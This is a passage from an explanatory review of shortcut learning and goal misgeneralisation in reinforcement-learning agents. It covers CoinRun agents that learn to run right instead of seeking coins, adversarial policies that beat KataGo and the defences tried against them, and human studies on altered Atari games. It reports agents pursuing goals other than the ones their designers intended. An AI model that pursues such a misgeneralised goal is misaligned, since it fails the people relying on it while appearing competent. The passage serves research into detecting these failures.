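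An agent running to the right will sometimes touch a coin by accident. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed visible coins somewhat less often than that, so the coin probably still influenced them slightly. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent overperformed by 3.63% and suggests that this may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. That would not explain the earlier result if the agent in the invisible-coin comparison avoided obstacles equally well.

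Langosco and colleagues then trained agents on sets of levels in which some of the coins were randomly placed. Doing this in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that an agent could cope with coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level. In the two-cue example, too, a small share of counterexamples was eventually enough to favour the intended solution. A CoinRun agent that runs past a coin gets no reward for that level, so with each counterexample, training pushes it strongly to change.

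Every training level ended at a wall with the coin beside it, so an agent that ran to the right-hand end could have been seeking the wall or just moving right. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right, which means it had learned to move right.

PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward and is used to assess whether those actions turned out well. Here the two were outputs of the same network, but they had learned different things. Across 950 images, the critic predicted much more reward near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin's visibility made no discernible difference. As the agent approached the permeable wall, the critic's prediction peaked just before it, yet the actor kept the agent moving past it.

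Heat maps of the critic highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. Someone relying on them could easily have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall, and only the test with a permeable wall showed that it was not.

### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. They trained an agent with the cheese always in the top right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around that corner, and enlarged the region in steps. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

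This took much more variation than CoinRun, probably because going to the corner remained a good policy. When the cheese is never far from the corner, a mouse that goes there first finds it only slightly later, so it loses little reward and training does little to correct the mistake.

In a second maze experiment, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so location could not mislead it. The test offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way. If the designers wanted the agent to collect lines, it learned the wrong goal, but nothing in its training distinguished "go to the line" from "go to yellow things". The result shows which of two equally good cues this kind of agent tends to follow, much as in the experiments where classifiers relied on the more available cue.

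In the last experiment, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen.

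The cue in this case was not perfectly correlated with success, because even in training the agent earned nothing for a key until it opened a chest. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which studies how to prevent the same failure, compares levels that have 3 keys and 10 chests with levels that have 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most 3 chests in either. When there are only 3 keys, it needs all of them, so an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that values only chests. When there are 10 keys, 7 of them are worthless, and the two agents behave quite differently.

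### Why this failure is hard to notice

The CoinRun agent's failure is harder to notice than that of the Pong agent, whose score falls from 18 to −15. The CoinRun agent jumps well, avoids enemies and reaches the end of the level, so a viewer who isn't thinking about the coin will see nothing wrong. Checks for common failures, such as dying or getting stuck, will not detect the fault either.

Reward is a less reliable warning here too. An agent that runs to the right picks up some coins by accident, and an agent that prioritises keys may still open most of the chests, only later than it should. A tester who saw a modest fall in reward might attribute it to harder levels. To notice the failure, the tester has to record separately whether the agent got what it was supposed to get and whether it moved competently.

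Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way of making this distinction. It compares two explanations of the agent's path through the game, which they write as τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path τ if an agent pursuing a goal produced it, averaged over possible reward functions R. p_dev(τ) is its probability if a simple device produced it by responding to each observation with a fixed rule, averaged over possible rules d. Each η is the prior probability of a goal or rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is, on average, greater than p_dev(τ).

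They tried this on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location came from a goal-seeking agent, but only 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games because it has to cover every goal and rule that might explain the behaviour. For CoinRun, the researchers had to form a hypothesis about what the agent was pursuing and test it.

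### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning, and a tree search explores the positions that might follow. Raising the number of positions searched per move, known as visits, makes KataGo stronger.

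The researchers trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo and having it learn only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. A hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass easily stopped this. With the rule in place, the researchers trained another adversary, which found a much more serious weakness.

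| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

These results are for KataGo without the passing rule, so the rule did not cause the losses. The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, it needs more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

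The adversary first lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary loses to human amateurs, while KataGo beats strong human players, so the adversary must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than playing better Go.

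People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from records of the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and could win even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used similar attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

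### Defences that stopped only the last attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with a small amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

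In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. In the first new defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

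| Defence | Visits per move | Won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

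All the attacks in the table use a ring of stones. Another adversary, which doesn't, beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Training this adversary took only 6% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The defences gave some protection. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries from the process as long as it used some search. The separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, so more search protected against that version of the attack. Stopping any one fixed attack also takes little computing power. But Tseng and colleagues could always train a new adversary that beat the defences, often with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defended program. These results run only to mid-2024 and do not cover networks that KataGo's developers have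 trained since.

### A shortcut or a gap in experience?

KataGo may have lost because it had little chance to learn how to judge large rings. In self-play, both sides share the same habits, so neither has much reason to build a ring and then exploit it. Large rings would therefore be rare in training, leaving a gap in KataGo's experience like that of the Hero agent that had never reached level 5.

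The shortcut explanation is that the network evaluates a group's safety with a rule that works for the groups in its own games but fails for rings. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, proposed that the convolutional network had learned a local procedure for deciding whether a group is alive, and that this procedure does not extend to larger groups. Such a rule would fit Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut well, because it would work against ordinary opponents but fail when someone arranged the stones so that a group's local appearance did not match its actual safety.

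These explanations are compatible, since a gap in the training games would allow a bad rule to survive, but they differ in what should happen when the gap is filled. If KataGo lacked only experience, many examples of rings should have taught it the general principle. It learned to handle the rings it had seen, but new adversaries could beat it by changing the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. People find all these versions about equally easy to defend against. This counts against the idea that KataGo only lacked examples, although rings made up a tiny part of its official training, and a much larger and more varied set might still teach it the principle.

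The vision transformer results make it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining candidate, but did not test a strong program trained another way. A transformer could also learn a local rule if nothing in its games required a better one.

Direct evidence of the rule is still missing. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, so that a ring was closed in one and open in the other. A few channels in layer 26 responded very differently, and training on ring positions changed the same channels. So the network does represent something about whether a ring is closed, but nobody has shown which feature of the position then leads it to evaluate the ring as safe. The evidence for a shortcut is therefore weaker in Go than in Pong, where researchers could read the comparison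 between the paddles in a decision tree.

### Beyond simplified Atari games

When an Atari game is simplified, it is often unclear how well any agent of the same kind could play it. Researchers can find out by training new agents on the altered game. DQN agents trained this way learned to play Space Invaders with moving shields well, but they did badly on Amidar with fewer enemies, even though that version looks easier. A test that relies on people's judgement of what is easy would have missed the Amidar result.

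The goal experiments can identify what an agent has learned to pursue because the agent is still able to pursue it. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to produce robust skills. Most Atari agents do not meet this condition because they train on a single version of a game. If such an agent had learned the wrong goal in Kangaroo, removing the monkeys might also destroy its ability to climb ladders, and researchers could not infer the goal from its score of zero.

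The Go results rule out two of the alternative explanations that make the Atari results hard to interpret. The adversary changes neither the rules nor the appearance of the stones, and KataGo can still win by playing well, so its defeats can't come from lost points or an altered picture, though the positions themselves may be unfamiliar. Because the adversary trained specifically to find a weakness, its 97% win rate doesn't measure how often KataGo would meet that weakness in normal play. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it since KataGo's release in 2019, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used the program.

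## Do people keep their scores when the same games are changed?

An agent's low score on an altered game is stronger evidence of shortcut learning if people can handle the same alteration. In the 2025 paper that introduced HackAtari, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues maintain that people can, and that agents fail on simpler versions of their games "contrary to humans". To support this, they paid people to play 15 of the Atari games, each in its original form and in one of the altered versions used to test agents.

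### How the researchers tested people

The researchers used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit adults who said they were fluent in English. Each person played one game in a web browser. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as the first evaluation, and then played the variation for 15 minutes as the second. Everyone received £7, plus a bonus of up to £3 based on their scores in both evaluations. Because a low score in either evaluation reduced the bonus, players had no reason to start badly and improve later.

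The researchers kept data from 128 of the 160 participants, and those 128 were aged 18 to 73. They dropped people who had not finished every phase, had clearly stopped playing or had reported technical difficulties. That leaves an average of eight or nine players per game. The paper, which Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues list as a preprint, gives the number as 134 in another passage, but the difference is too small to matter much.

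For each person and phase, the researchers calculated the interquartile mean of the scores, then averaged these means across people. The table gives the averages with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column gives the performance change, calculated with the formula.

| Game and change | Original | Variation | Change in lead over random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix, hero replaced by Obelix | 1,358 (458 to 2,462) | 20,384 (4,624 to 39,712) | +1,509% |
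| River Raid, firing restricted | 2,407 (1,428 to 3,584) | 13,223 (8,391 to 18,407) | +1,355% |
| Frostbite, ice floes still | 1,373 (167 to 2,834) | 7,540 (1,369 to 15,306) | +479% |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 460 (200 to 791) | 2,431 (1,616 to 3,414) | +429% |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 (331 to 5,397) | 12,192 (6,836 to 17,288) | +377% |
| Amidar, new player character | 115 (46 to 220) | 360 (52 to 930) | +218% |
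| Bowling, only two pins | 110 (88 to 129) | 192 (157 to 220) | +118% |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 17.7 (12 to 22) | 35.8 (32 to 39) | +99% |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 (148 to 338) | 287 (175 to 436) | +61% |
| Pong, lazy opponent | −15.2 (−18 to −10) | −12.2 (−17 to −6) | +55% |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 8.4 (3 to 14) | 10.3 (4 to 19) | +32% |
| StarGunner, no mountains | 2,436 (846 to 5,056) | 2,937 (1,200 to 5,197) | +30% |
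| Boxing, player red | −2.8 (−5 to 0) | −0.9 (−7 to 6) | No lead in either version |
| Bank Heist, two banks become police cars | 269 (98 to 506) | 242 (72 to 470) | −5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 (518 to 1,492) | 674 (305 to 1,206) | −37% |

The chart by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues comparing people with agents has somewhat different percentages for people, such as +1,658% for Asterix. Those figures fit a calculation that subtracts the same random score, taken from earlier research, from both versions of a game. The agents' figures fit the stated formula, which uses a separate random score for each version. The mismatch doesn't turn any gain into a loss.

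People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. In six of them (Asterix, River Raid, Kangaroo, Seaquest, Bowling and Freeway), the intervals for the two versions don't overlap, although part of the rise in Asterix comes from a change in scoring. In Frostbite the average rose more than fivefold, but the intervals are wide enough to overlap. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real improvement, because the same people played both versions. If a weak player and a strong player both doubled their scores, the gain would be consistent even though the group's scores were widely spread. The paper reports that most players did at least as well on the variation as on the original.

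### Beginners in Pong and Boxing

A score of −15 in Pong means losing by about 21 points to 6. People averaged that score in the ordinary game, and PPO collapsed to it against the lazy opponent. By the formula, PPO's score changed by −85% and people's by +55%, yet they finished only a few points apart in the altered game. Four of the five agents that collapsed scored within the people's interval for altered Pong, −17 to −6.

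In Breakout, MDQN lost about 95% of its lead over random play when the paddle and ball turned red, but its remaining 15 points were still more than the average person scored in either version. In Boxing, people did slightly worse than random play before anything changed, so they had no measurable skill to lose.

A low starting score also inflates percentage gains. In the original River Raid, people scored only 873 points more than random play, and the two intervals overlapped. Dividing by this small lead gives a gain of 1,355%, although the raw score rose about fivefold.

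These players scored well below the standard reference human in all 15 games. In Seaquest, for example, they averaged 2,626 points, compared with 42,055 for the reference human. The set-up may have contributed, because the games ran on a remote server and any connection delay would hurt most in a fast game like Pong. The researchers deliberately avoided professional players because they might do well on almost any game at first sight, so a good score on the variation would not show that they had adapted what they learned from the original. This reason is sensible, but the researchers could still have given people without unusual talent more than half an hour of practice.

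In most games, however, the beginners' scores had room to fall. Their whole interval lay above the interval for random play in 14 of the 15 variations, all except Boxing. If they had lost 85% of their lead in Pong, as PPO did, they would have scored about −19.8, which is outside their interval. So the results are reasonable evidence that beginners kept the modest skill they had. They are much weaker evidence about whether a person good enough to beat the Pong opponent would still beat it after the change.

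### People could learn during the test

The agents' weights stayed fixed when they played a variation, while people had 15 minutes to work out what had changed. Someone puzzled by the stationary ice in Frostbite can lose a few lives, realise they have to walk to the right spot, and then play well.

The interquartile mean can hide a person's initial failure on a variation, because it leaves out the lowest quarter of their games. If someone scores 0, 10, 12 and 14 in four games, their interquartile mean is 11, which doesn't reflect the failure in the first game. Yet that first game is the fairest one to compare with an agent that cannot learn.

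Agents probably would not have done much better with the same opportunity. At the console's normal speed, 15 minutes of play is 54,000 frames, or 13,500 decisions for an agent that acts on every fourth frame. The study's PPO agents updated their weights after every 1,280 decisions, so they would have made about ten updates. An agent that scores zero in Kangaroo would also have no rewards to learn from until it earned some by chance.

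People therefore probably have a real advantage in these games, but the study cannot show whether something they learned in the original game carried over at once or they relearned quickly. Only immediate carry-over would contrast with what the researchers found in agents, because the researchers tested the agents without further training. Quick relearning would be an equally interesting difference, but it would be a difference in learning speed.

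### The altered game always came second

Everyone played the original first, so people had at least 25 minutes of experience by the time they reached the variation. Beginners often improve quickly, so some of the gains in the table may come from practice alone.

A player might average 10 points in the first evaluation and be on course to reach 15 after another quarter of an hour on the original game. If the player switches to the variation instead and averages 13, the study would record a 30% gain, even though the change to the game made the score 2 points lower than it would have been. Gains of about this size, such as those in Breakout and StarGunner, are therefore poor evidence that a variation is easier.

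Practice is a much less plausible explanation for the largest gains. Scores rose more than fivefold in Kangaroo and doubled in Freeway, and in both games the change removed the main obstacle. Players may also have been tired by the last phase, which would have lowered their scores on the variation.

Practice on one version of a game can raise a player's score on another only if some of the skill transfers. In agents it often doesn't. Farebrother and colleagues found that further training on ordinary Freeway eventually made an agent worse in heavy traffic. So if people scored higher on the variations because they had practised on the original, that would weaken the claim that the variations are easier more than the claim that people can cope with them.

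### What the players knew

Before playing, people read a page that explained the game's objective, scoring and controls. The agents had only the screen and the points. In Kangaroo, a person who has read that the aim is to rescue the joey knows where to go once the monkeys have disappeared, whereas PPO had to infer an aim from its rewards. Some of the gap between people and agents in this game may therefore come from the instructions rather than from what people learned by playing.

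The paper is less clear about whether people knew in advance what would change. The researchers explained the study's design, so players probably expected an altered game in the last phase. They also asked players to identify the modification, which would have been a strange question if the instructions had already described it. Players therefore likely discovered the change for themselves, but the paper never explicitly states that the researchers kept it secret. If the researchers did describe it beforehand, players could have planned a response before seeing the new version.

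Warning players about the change would hardly have helped in several of the variations. In the altered Freeway, players can see that the cars have stopped, and in Pong, knowing that the opponent will freeze does not make the ball easier to hit. A warning would be more useful in Frostbite, where players have to work out a new way to reach the ice.

### Who and what the researchers selected

Dropping people who had clearly stopped playing is normal in online research, where some participants lose interest. But the researchers did not make the same allowance for agents. When Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent stood still on altered boards, its low scores counted as failures. A person who gave up because a variation made no sense to them could have been excluded from the human data. The researchers excluded 32 people in total but do not report how many were excluded for each reason, so readers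 cannot tell how often this happened, if at all.

The researchers also chose the 15 variations partly because they expected people to maintain or improve their scores on them, so 13 gains in 15 games does not mean that people cope with about 87% of all possible changes. The human scores were still a real test of that expectation, because it could have turned out wrong, as it did in Ms. Pac-Man.

### Two games in which people lost ground

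In Bank Heist, the player drives through a maze of streets, robbing banks and avoiding the police. The variation replaces two banks with police cars but also increases the reward for a robbery. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues point out that players who can shake off the police may gain from this, while others will lose. People's average score fell from 269 to 242, a small difference compared with the width of the intervals. Whether this version is simpler is debatable, but people kept nearly all of their lead over random play, while all five agents tested scored zero.

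The drop in Ms. Pac-Man was larger. The player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and the variation changes the maze's layout. People lost 37% of their lead over random play, while the agents lost between 67% and 98% by the same formula.

The researchers offer two explanations for the drop in people's scores. One is fatigue, since Ms. Pac-Man is among the most complex and stressful of the games, and most players' scores had already fallen slightly between practice and the first evaluation. The other is that people had learned a safe route through the first maze that did not help in the second. The researchers call this overfitting, which is much the same fault they criticise in agents.

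The study cannot show which explanation is right. Sending the players back to the first maze for a few minutes would have helped, because players who had memorised a route would have recovered their scores, while tired players would have continued to score poorly. The drop is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that all 15 variations are simplifications, since a variation on which people score a third less meets their definition only if we assume that fatigue explains the fall.

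### Where the contrast holds

Raw scores on the variations avoid many of these problems because they do not depend on how well anyone played the original. In five games, the lower bound of the human interval is higher than the average score of every pixel agent tested.

| Altered game | People's average | Bottom of people's interval | Best pixel agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Raid | 13,223 | 8,391 | 1,656 |
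| Seaquest | 12,192 | 6,836 | 1,392 |
| Frostbite | 7,540 | 1,369 | 198 |
| Kangaroo | 2,431 | 1,616 | 81 |
| Bank Heist | 242 | 72 | 0 |

People with less than an hour's experience of a game outplayed agents that had trained on it for the equivalent of 39 days. Practice, instructions and learning during the test may all have contributed to the gap, but it is too large to dismiss as an artefact of using percentages. In Freeway, the contrast holds for only five of the six agents. They did badly when the cars stopped, while people coped easily, but the sixth agent, IMPALA, averaged 35, about the same as people.

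In all these games, the variation changes how the game works. The evidence about changes in appearance is much weaker. People were very bad at Boxing with or without a red boxer, and in StarGunner every agent still scored more than three times as much as people after the mountains disappeared. A good human player would very likely cope easily with a change of colour, but this study did not test good players.

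The human scores also can't show why an agent failed. Even when people succeed at the changed game, the agent may have failed because it relied on a shortcut, lacked a skill or was shown an unfamiliar picture.

### A cleaner experiment

A better study would begin with players who had practised until they reached a fixed standard, such as winning at Pong more often than they lost. They would then have a skill to lose. The researchers would divide them at random into three groups. One would play the original and then the variation, another would play them in the opposite order, and the last would play the original twice. The group that never switches would measure how much scores change through practice and fatigue alone. Writing S₁ and S₂ for a group's average scores in the first and second sessions, the researchers could estimate

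effect of the change = (S₂ − S₁ for the group that moves to the variation) − (S₂ − S₁ for the group that stays on the original)

For the imaginary player who went from 10 to 13 but would have reached 15 without the change, this gives (13 − 10) − (15 − 10) = −2, the true effect of the change. The group that plays the variation first would show whether the result depends on the order.

An agent cannot read a description of the game, so some human players should receive only the controls and the advice to score as many points as possible. Comparing them with players who also read about the objective would measure how much the description helps. Nobody should be told beforehand whether or how the game will change.

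The researchers would then compare people with agents in two ways. First, they would fix each agent's weights and compare its score with people's scores in their first game on the variation. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues could make a version of this comparison without recruiting anyone new, because the existing study recorded every action and reward. Second, they would let the agents keep learning for the same 15 minutes of play as people and compare how quickly each recovers. How fast an agent learns depends heavily on its settings, so the researchers should tune those settings on other games first.

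Researchers could also match skill by testing a less trained agent. They can save copies of an agent throughout its training, so they could take a Pong agent from when it played as well as the people in this study, scoring −15, and test it against the lazy opponent. If it kept its score, part of the contrast in Pong would come from comparing expert agents with human beginners, but if it fell to −20, the difference in skill could not be the explanation.

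## What do people bring to a new game that these agents lack?

Beginners outscored the trained pixel agents in the altered versions of Kangaroo, Seaquest and Frostbite. A common explanation in cognitive science is that people think of a game as objects that obey rules. A Freeway player knows that cars drive along their lanes and that a collision wastes time, and uses this to work out when to cross. If one rule changes, the player can replace it and keep the others, which a policy that maps images directly to actions can't do because it has no separate rules.

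### Crossing the road with and without rules

When the cars in Freeway stop, nearly everything a human player knows about the game is still true. The chicken still moves up and down, a collision still delays it, and reaching the far side still earns a point. The player drops only the rule about how cars move, imagines the chicken walking up the screen, foresees no collision and crosses, without ever having practised with stationary cars.

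Revising the rule takes very little evidence. Suppose an ideal reasoner is 99% sure that a car is moving, and a slow car has a one-in-two chance of staying put from one frame to the next. After ten frames without movement, or a sixth of a second, the odds that the car is moving fall from 99:1 to about 0.1:1 (99 × (1/2)¹⁰), a probability of roughly 9%.

The following account of the agent's behaviour is an interpretation, because the rule it learned is hard to read from its weights. During training, some arrangements of cars came to raise the probability of moving up, and others the probability of waiting. The network did not have to learn that cars move as a fact separate from when to wait. If the stopped cars resemble a scene in which waiting helped during training, the network chooses to wait. The scene then stays the same, so the agent keeps waiting. This would explain why four of the six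 agents scored zero, but not why IMPALA succeeded in the same version of the game.

Shortcuts make adaptation even harder. A person who knows how the ball moves in Pong can ignore a frozen opponent, because the ball's path doesn't depend on the opponent's height once the ball is in flight. An agent that scored by copying the opponent's position was under little pressure during training to learn how the ball moves, so it has little else to use when that position stops being a reliable cue.

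### Playing Frostbite for a different reason

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) argues that people differ most clearly from these agents when the goal changes. Its examples for the game Frostbite include getting the lowest possible score, coming as close as possible to 300 points without going over, touching every ice floe exactly once, and beating a friend by only a little. The paper argues that people can adopt any of these goals immediately, whereas a DQN agent would need substantial retraining.

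The reason lies in what DQN learns. For each state s and action a, it estimates a value

Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over the next actions a′]

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. The game's scoring is therefore mixed into every value. A player with a model of the game keeps the rules, which determine what will happen, apart from the goal, which determines what is worth having, and can swap the goal and plan again.

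An agent can't even rely on picking the action with the lowest Q-value to get the lowest score. Each Q-value estimates the score from taking an action and then playing as well as possible, so the lowest one indicates the worst single move, which may not be part of the worst overall plan.

Lake and colleagues did not test their claim about people and these goals in an experiment, although it is plausible. Their evidence on learning speed is also informal. Two of them watched about two minutes of expert play, practised for 15 to 20 minutes, and then scored 7,810 and 6,710 in single games. The professional tester in the DQN research averaged 4,335. The two may not be typical, since the beginners in the HackAtari study averaged only 1,373 in ordinary Frostbite.

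Networks have also improved since 2016. The original DQN earned less than a tenth of the professional's score in the test that Lake and colleagues cite, while four of the six agents that Blüml and colleagues tested scored over 5,000. Better training had closed the gap in skill at the ordinary game, but the performance of all six agents still collapsed when the ice stopped moving.

### Hiding what people already know

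If people learn quickly because they already know about objects, they should learn more slowly when that knowledge doesn't help. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, takes a key and reaches a door. The researchers recruited 120 people for each version of the game. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but didn't tell them the aim.

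| Version | What changed | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Meanings hidden | Objects and ladders became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Meanings reversed | Enemies looked like coins, ladders like fire | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden | Plain blocks again, with decoy blocks all along the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Uses hidden | Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
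| Similarity hidden | Uses hidden, and every platform and ladder looked different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Ladders changed | Climbing needed alternate left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| All visual knowledge hidden | Objects, meanings, uses and similarity all masked | 20 | 40 |

Rotating the screen, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the controls.

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When the key and door were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. When all familiar visual cues were hidden, many players gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game, a strategy that researchers criticise in agents.

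Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important prior knowledge is that distinct objects are worth investigating, followed by the expectation that things which look alike behave alike, and then by knowledge of what objects mean or are used for. They note that infants acquire these kinds of knowledge in roughly the same order.

The ranking is less certain than the totals suggest, because some versions hide two things at once. Hiding meanings added 2.5 minutes to the original time, and the decoys then added 3.4. Hiding uses added 2.9 minutes, and removing similarity added a further 2.9. Hiding meanings had a larger proportional effect than adding the decoys, because it multiplied the time by 2.4 while the decoys multiplied it by 1.8.

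The full game was too large for a reinforcement learning agent, so the researchers gave one a smaller game masked in similar ways. Because the only reward came at the end, they used an agent with an extra incentive to explore. Hiding meanings, objects or uses made no significant difference to how long the agent took to learn, but hiding similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. The researchers attribute the effect of hiding similarity to the agent's convolutional network, which has a built-in preference for similarity because it processes the same visual pattern in the same way wherever it appears.

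This agent learned each version from scratch, so its steady performance doesn't show the robustness that the Atari agents lacked. Replacing a key with a plain block doesn't hurt an agent that has never seen a key, but it may cause one trained on the original picture to fail. The comparison also uses only five successful runs per version, too few to rule out modest differences.

Visual knowledge doesn't account for the whole gap in speed between people and the agent. In a preliminary experiment with a simpler game, people made about 3,000 key inputs a minute. At that rate, 20 minutes in the fully masked game would be about 60,000 inputs, while the agent needed about 4 million to solve the simpler game. But people playing the masked game still knew that things fall and that arrow keys move a character, and those who gave up may have been the slowest.

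### An agent that infers the rules

Researchers can also test the explanation by giving an agent some of the knowledge that people have. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built EMPA, an agent that learns a description of each game and uses it to plan. The description covers how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what wins or loses the game.

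EMPA scores a candidate description θ by how well it explains the observed states s after the agent's actions a:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) p(θ)

The prior p(θ) is the same for every description, so which one is most probable depends only on the observations. A game with only ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. EMPA narrows them down by deliberately bringing together kinds of object that it has not yet seen touch, even if it has to plan a long route. It chooses actions by simulating possible futures under the most probable description, giving itself internal rewards for reaching goals and subgoals and for getting closer to them. When a new level rearranges the objects, the description still applies and EMPA only has to change its plan.

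The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people playing each game. They measured learning efficiency as

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps to completion)

In Bait, for example, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA and the median person both won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, which gives a κ of at least 0.005. Double DQN, a common variant of DQN, took 250,000 steps to win two levels and had won no more by a million steps. If we count only the steps up to its last win, its κ was 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, more than 1,500 times lower than EMPA's.

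EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN was over 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient in 22. Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, did no better on average. Part of this gap is expected, because people usually finished within 1,000 actions, when deep agents are still mostly acting at random. Tsividis and colleagues say they don't regard deep RL as a serious account of how people learn.

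In the game Butterflies, Double DQN won the first four levels in as few as 20,000 steps but could not win the fifth in a million steps. The obstacles in the fifth level had a slightly different layout, and Double DQN's learned policy did not generalise to it, while people and EMPA had no trouble.

EMPA had an advantage over pixel agents because it received a list of objects instead of a picture and searched for rules in the same language the designers had used to write the games. The games also waited for its moves, while people had to play in real time. The results show that knowledge of objects and rules can be enough for an agent to learn games of this kind at human-like speed. They do not establish that people's minds work the same way or that a network would need built-in knowledge to do as well. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in a world that its language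 describes less well.

### A head start or a better way to learn?

A reviewer of the Frostbite argument objected that people and DQN are solving different tasks, because people come to Frostbite after years of solving related problems, while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agree, and take no position on how much of people's knowledge is innate rather than learned. People's advantage could therefore come mostly from what they learned before the game and only partly from how they learn during it.

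Prior experience could also explain why people are less likely to learn the Pong shortcut. Anyone who has caught a ball expects the ball to matter. In the earlier example of a network with two cues, this would be like starting with a weight of 1 on the ball and 0 on the opponent. The training error would already be zero, so the same learning method, gradient descent, would not put any weight on the opponent.

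Written instructions are a smaller part of the head start. Tsividis and colleagues told players only which keys to use and that they should work out the rest. They also showed every object as a square of a random colour, so its appearance gave no clues. People still learned most games within minutes.

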